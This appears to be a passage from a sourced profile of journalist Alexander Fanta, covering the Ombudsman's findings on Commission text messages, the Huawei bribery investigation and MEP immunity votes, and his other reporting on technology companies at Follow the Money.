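The Ombudsman's proposals on deletion were suggestions, which carry less weight than a recommendation. She suggested that the Commission preserve any document, registered or not, from the moment someone requests it until the applicant has exhausted every means of challenging a refusal. She also suggested that it keep messages between commissioners and heads of state, heads of government or ministers for a reasonable period. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to retain text messages sent by heads of state* (2026)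 takes its headline from the second suggestion, but the finding of maladministration concerned how the Commission had handled the request. The European Commission (2026) replied on 25 August, and the case appears to still be open.

Euronews (2025) reported that, while the inquiry was under way, Anjinho acknowledged "challenges" over access to documents but defended the Commission's goodwill.

### The rules after the two cases

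In its 2022 reply about the Pfizer texts, the Commission had promised new guidance on messaging. Access Info warned at the time that telling staff not to use messaging apps for work would remove the need to keep records, even though officials would go on making decisions by text. In December 2024, the Commission added an annex to its rules of procedure. Under the annex, staff may not use messaging apps for important information that is not short-lived, unless the interest of the service requires it. They must also follow recommendations on automatic deletion, the practice that had defeated Fanta's second request. Two legal challenges to the annex were before the General Court when Anjinho made her recommendation, and she declined to judge the annex before the court did.

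The Commission used a different defence in another case. In June 2026, Anjinho opened an inquiry into the "Washington Group", a chat between von der Leyen and other leaders. Bereziuk's *The EU Ombudsman launches investigation into von der Leyenʼs secret chat*, drawing on Follow the Money's reporting, lists Volodymyr Zelensky, Macron and the leaders of Germany, Italy and Britain among the chat's members. The complainant, whom the Ombudsman does not name, had asked the Commission to preserve and release the messages. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission dealt with a request for public access*, the Commission refused in order to protect international relations, a ground that no public interest can override, and did not say whether it held any such documents.

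Fanta's other work on official secrecy includes the #Missingmails project on deleted official emails, a report with Peter Teffer on the Commission's document portal, and the Secrecy Tracker newsletter.

Other journalists share his complaint about delays. On 28 October 2026, the Committee to Protect Journalists, or CPJ (2026), and 15 media outlets, journalists' associations and press freedom groups wrote to von der Leyen. They urged the Commission to improve journalists' access to its documents and warned that delays were harming public debate across Europe.

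## What has he done at Follow the Money, and what is his role now?

Fanta joined Follow the Money between September 2023, when he left netzpolitik.org, and the spring of 2024. None of his profiles gives the date. The earliest known listing of him there is *FOI journalists in Europe unite* (2024), Dataharvest's programme entry for a panel on 1 June. The conference organisers introduced him as an investigative journalist focused on technology companies and their lobbying in the EU, and described his beat in much the same way a year later.

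He had covered that beat for netzpolitik.org too, but he now works alongside reporters who specialise in corruption. One of them, Simon Van Dorpe, reported with him on Huawei and Google. According to Follow the Money, Van Dorpe has also reported on a corruption scandal at NATO and on the money laundering investigation into Didier Reynders, a former EU justice commissioner.

### Huawei's lobbying in Brussels

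Early on 13 March 2025, Belgian police raided the EU office of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and the homes of its lobbyists. They searched 21 addresses in Belgium and Portugal, suspecting the lobbyists of bribing members of the European Parliament. Follow the Money broke the news that day with two Belgian partners, the daily *Le Soir* and the weekly *Knack*. Eunews also credited Reporters United, a group of Greek investigative journalists, and reported that the police file was code-named *Génération*.

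Dataharvest's organisers describe Fanta as part of an international team behind the investigation. Follow the Money credits him, Van Dorpe and Lisanne van Vucht with revealing how Huawei's EU lobbying "went rogue", but does not specify what each contributed.

The first report relied on anonymous sources, some close to the police investigation and others who had worked for Huawei. Those close to the investigation said it had begun about two years earlier, after a tip-off from the Belgian secret service, and that around 15 current and former MEPs were "on the radar". They described suspected bribes of expensive football tickets, luxurious trips to China and cash. Some of the money had allegedly passed through a Portuguese company.

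Prosecutors confirmed that they had questioned several people about bribery in the Parliament. They also suspected that the payments had been disguised as conference expenses and sent through intermediaries, according to OCCRP's *Belgian-Led Raids Target Huawei Bribery Scheme in EU Parliament*. They withheld further details because of the presumption of innocence, so the number of MEPs came from the reporters' sources. Accounts of that number also differed. Belga News Agency's *Huawei reiterates 'zero tolerance' for corruption amid EU bribery allegations* counted parliamentary staff among the 15 and placed most of them in Italy and eastern Europe.

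#### The company and its lobbyist

Huawei had good reason to seek political support. Several EU countries had restricted or banned its equipment in their 5G networks after the United States and the Commission warned that Beijing could use it for espionage. The former employees told Follow the Money that over the previous five years the company had moved closer to the Chinese government and become more hostile to the West. One cause they named was the arrest in Canada of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and the daughter of its founder. Huawei strongly denies that the Chinese government interferes in its business. Former staff can give a useful account of a company's mood, but they may have grievances, and their anonymity makes their claims hard to check.

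Follow the Money also examined Huawei's open lobbying. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Bribes and Backdoors*, the outlet found that from 2019 Huawei joined more think tanks and lobby groups in Brussels and paid them considerably more. Such memberships are legal. This part of the investigation is the closest to Fanta's earlier study of Google's grants to publishers, since both concern what a company gains by funding organisations that others regard as independent.

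The main suspect is Valerio Ottati, a Belgian-Italian lobbyist who joined Huawei in 2019 and became its director of EU public affairs. He had previously spent ten years as an assistant to two Italian MEPs, one centre-right and one centre-left, who both belonged to a parliamentary group dealing with China. Follow the Money could not immediately reach him for its first report.

*Huawei's Chief EU Parliament Lobbyist Arrested*, an article in the magazine The European Conservative, reports that former colleagues said Ottati had boasted of "having MEPs on the payroll". They also said he had remained at the centre of Huawei's lobbying for more than four years despite numerous internal warnings, and some claimed his superiors approved of his methods. The account of his boasts probably comes from Follow the Money's reporting, because one of the articles it lists with its podcast episode on the case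 is about a Huawei lobbyist who bragged about corruption at the office.

The claim about his superiors is more serious than the boasts. A lobbyist may exaggerate his influence to impress colleagues, but managers who knowingly allowed bribes would implicate the company. Follow the Money's sources said the police were also looking into Huawei's role.

#### The letter on 5G

Much of the case concerns an open letter that eight MEPs sent to three European commissioners in January 2021. The MEPs objected to the "politicisation" of 5G and dismissed the security concerns as unsubstantiated. Mobile Europe's *Brussels expands probe into alleged bribery of MEPs and staff by Huawei* credits *Politico* and Follow the Money with reporting that prosecutors were investigating whether Huawei had illegally paid the signatories.

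The alleged sums are small. The European Conservative's *'Huaweigate'* puts them at up to €15,000 for the letter's author and €1,500 for each MEP who co-signed it. If the author was one of the eight, the promises came to no more than €25,500. Investigators believe Ottati used fake invoices to a Brussels events firm to move the money into Portuguese bank accounts. The magazine attributes these claims to the authorities.

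Heise's *Brussels corruption affair surrounding Huawei* reports that investigators also suspect a link between the transfers and amendments favourable to Huawei drafted by Fulvio Martusciello, an MEP from Italy's Forza Italia. MEPs are free to support a company's position, so neither the letter nor an amendment is evidence of a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the politicians received or accepted something in return.

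Those under suspicion deny the allegations. Martusciello told *Le Soir* that he had never received money or any other benefit from Huawei. Five signatories told Euronews that nobody had paid them or offered them an inducement to support the letter. Several current and former MEPs tried to distance themselves from the letter when *Politico* contacted them, and lawyers for a former adviser and an assistant rejected the accusations against their clients. Huawei said that it took the allegations seriously, would cooperate urgently with the investigators and had "zero tolerance" for corruption.

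#### Charges and lobbying bans

In the week after the raids, prosecutors charged four people with active corruption (offering or paying bribes) and belonging to a criminal organisation, and a fifth with money laundering. The number charged later rose to at least eight, including a senior Huawei executive, according to The European Conservative's *EU Cuts Huawei Lobby Ties Amid Corruption Scandal and Security Fears*.

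*EU Lobbying scandal related to Huawei* (Genovese, 2025) reported that the raids led to a temporary ban on Huawei's lobbyists. The Commission stopped meeting the company's representatives in March 2025 and later cut contact with associations and intermediaries representing it. The later step affected the kind of indirect lobbying that Follow the Money had described. DigitalEurope, a technology industry association, also excluded Huawei's lobbyists, but the German campaign group LobbyControl complained that the think tanks Bruegel, CEPS and CERRE were still in contact with the company. The institutions were reacting to a police operation and would probably have taken these measures without the journalists' work.

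#### The dispute over immunity

Belgian prosecutors needed the Parliament's permission to pursue sitting MEPs. The authorities may not arrest a sitting MEP or restrict the MEP's freedom unless they catch the MEP committing a crime. The prosecutors asked the Parliament to lift the immunity of four members and waited more than a year for an answer.

On 4 June 2026, Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament shields MEPs from Huawei corruption probe*, relayed a *Politico* report that the Parliament had voted to protect all four. That was probably a committee vote, because on 16 June the Parliament lifted Martusciello's immunity by 344 votes to 234, with 25 abstentions (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU strips immunity from Italian MEP in Huawei bribery probe*). Martusciello leads the Italian delegation in the centre-right European People's Party group, which makes him one of the most senior politicians in the case.

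The other three kept their immunity, including Salvatore De Meo, also of Forza Italia, and Daniel Attard of Malta's Labour Party. Telopoulos (2026) reported from Greece in *Huawei-gate* that the different outcomes drew accusations of double standards.

Martusciello lost his immunity, but on the day of the vote prosecutors had not accused him or De Meo of a specific offence, and both denied involvement, according to Il Post's *Il Parlamento Europeo ha revocato l'immunità a Fulvio Martusciello di Forza Italia* (2026). No one has cleared the three who kept their immunity, either. Attard's protection from arrest ends with his mandate, and prosecutors might then try again, although Illum's *Il-Parlament Ewropew jivvota favur Daniel Attard fil-każ marbut ma' Huawei* treats the vote as effectively closing the matter for him.

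No later step in the case seems to have become public. The police operation and the charges confirm the first report's central claim, that Belgium was investigating Huawei's lobbyists for bribery. The estimate of 15 MEPs has less support so far, since prosecutors sought to lift the immunity of only a handful. Some of the others may have left the Parliament, and prosecutors don't need its permission to investigate former members.

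### Other work on technology companies

In April 2025, Fanta wrote about Sebastian Kurz, the former Austrian chancellor, who co-founded the Israeli cybersecurity company Dream after leaving politics. The article, *Omstreden Oostenrijkse ex-kanselier smeert overheden Israëlische cybersecurity aan* (Fanta, 2025), appeared in Follow the Money's Dutch edition. Its harsh headline translates roughly as "Controversial Austrian ex-chancellor palms off Israeli cybersecurity on governments", and the Dutch verb implies that the buyers would be better off without the product.

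He covered Google again that autumn. He and Van Dorpe explained how the company had secured its hold on the internet through what Follow the Money calls "controversial business strategies", how European regulators came to consider breaking it up, and why the United States might block a breakup. The investigation concerned Google's market power rather than its grants to publishers, the subject of his 2020 study. Fanta and Follow the Money had each once received money from Google, but this evidently did not stop them from investigating the company.

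Fanta and Yara van Heugten investigated Shein, a Chinese online retailer of very cheap clothes that was hoping to go public. They examined its aggressive methods of recruiting users, which had already drawn European regulators' attention, and found signs of weakness behind its impressive growth figures.

Fanta has also tried to explain why Europe remains dependent on American technology, from cloud servers to everyday apps. In a post introducing his explanation, Follow the Money (2025) mentioned two of his examples, an outage at Amazon's cloud business AWS and a "data breach" at Zivver, a secure messaging company for health and legal data. An outage can stop European services from working, while the concern about Zivver was who could read the data.

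Fanta's colleagues Sebastiaan Brommersma and Siem Eikelenboom carried out the Zivver investigation. They reported that the company could access private messages despite its promises, and that the data had come within reach of an American firm led by former Israeli spies. That is a serious weakness, but most readers would take a "breach" to mean that an outsider had actually obtained the data. Fanta used the case to make a broader argument about dependence.

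He discussed Shein, Huawei and Google as a guest on Follow the Money's English-language podcast between July and November 2025, in episodes of about half an hour each. He does not appear to host the programme. His colleague Lise Witteman, who was not a party to the dispute over von der Leyen's messages to the head of Pfizer, was the guest for a September episode about them.

### Artificial intelligence since late 2023

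Fanta does not appear to have published an investigation of AI policy at Follow the Money. There is no known article by him on the final AI Act, its code of practice for general-purpose models (AI systems that can perform many tasks), its 2026 amendments or lobbying by AI companies. This is surprising for a reporter who covers technology lobbying in Brussels and who asked in 2021 whether industry had influenced the Commission's draft of the Act. He may have left the subject to others while he worked on Huawei, Google and his access requests. He may also have written shorter pieces on it that neither his profiles nor the podcast mention.

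Some of his colleagues have reported on related subjects. Salsabil Fayed, Alistair Keepe and Ada Homolova found that the most influential think tanks in Brussels receive a third of their funding from American sources, including large technology companies. Vas Panagiotopoulos, a Greek journalist, reported for the outlet on public subsidies to spyware makers. Follow the Money does not name Fanta as a contributor to either investigation.

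### His present role

Several biographies online are out of date. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the European Journalism Observatory and Nieman Reports still describe Fanta as a journalist at netzpolitik.org. His author page on Journa, a site that collects journalists' articles, lists Follow the Money first, and also lists *Politico* and the Belgian site Apache, without dates for his work at either.

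Fanta probably still reports for Follow the Money on technology companies and their lobbying in the EU. His most recent known job title, in the 2025 Dataharvest programme, is investigative reporter with Follow the Money. His latest known dated work there is the podcast episode on Google, published on 26 November 2025. There is no known byline from 2026, but also no sign that he has left.
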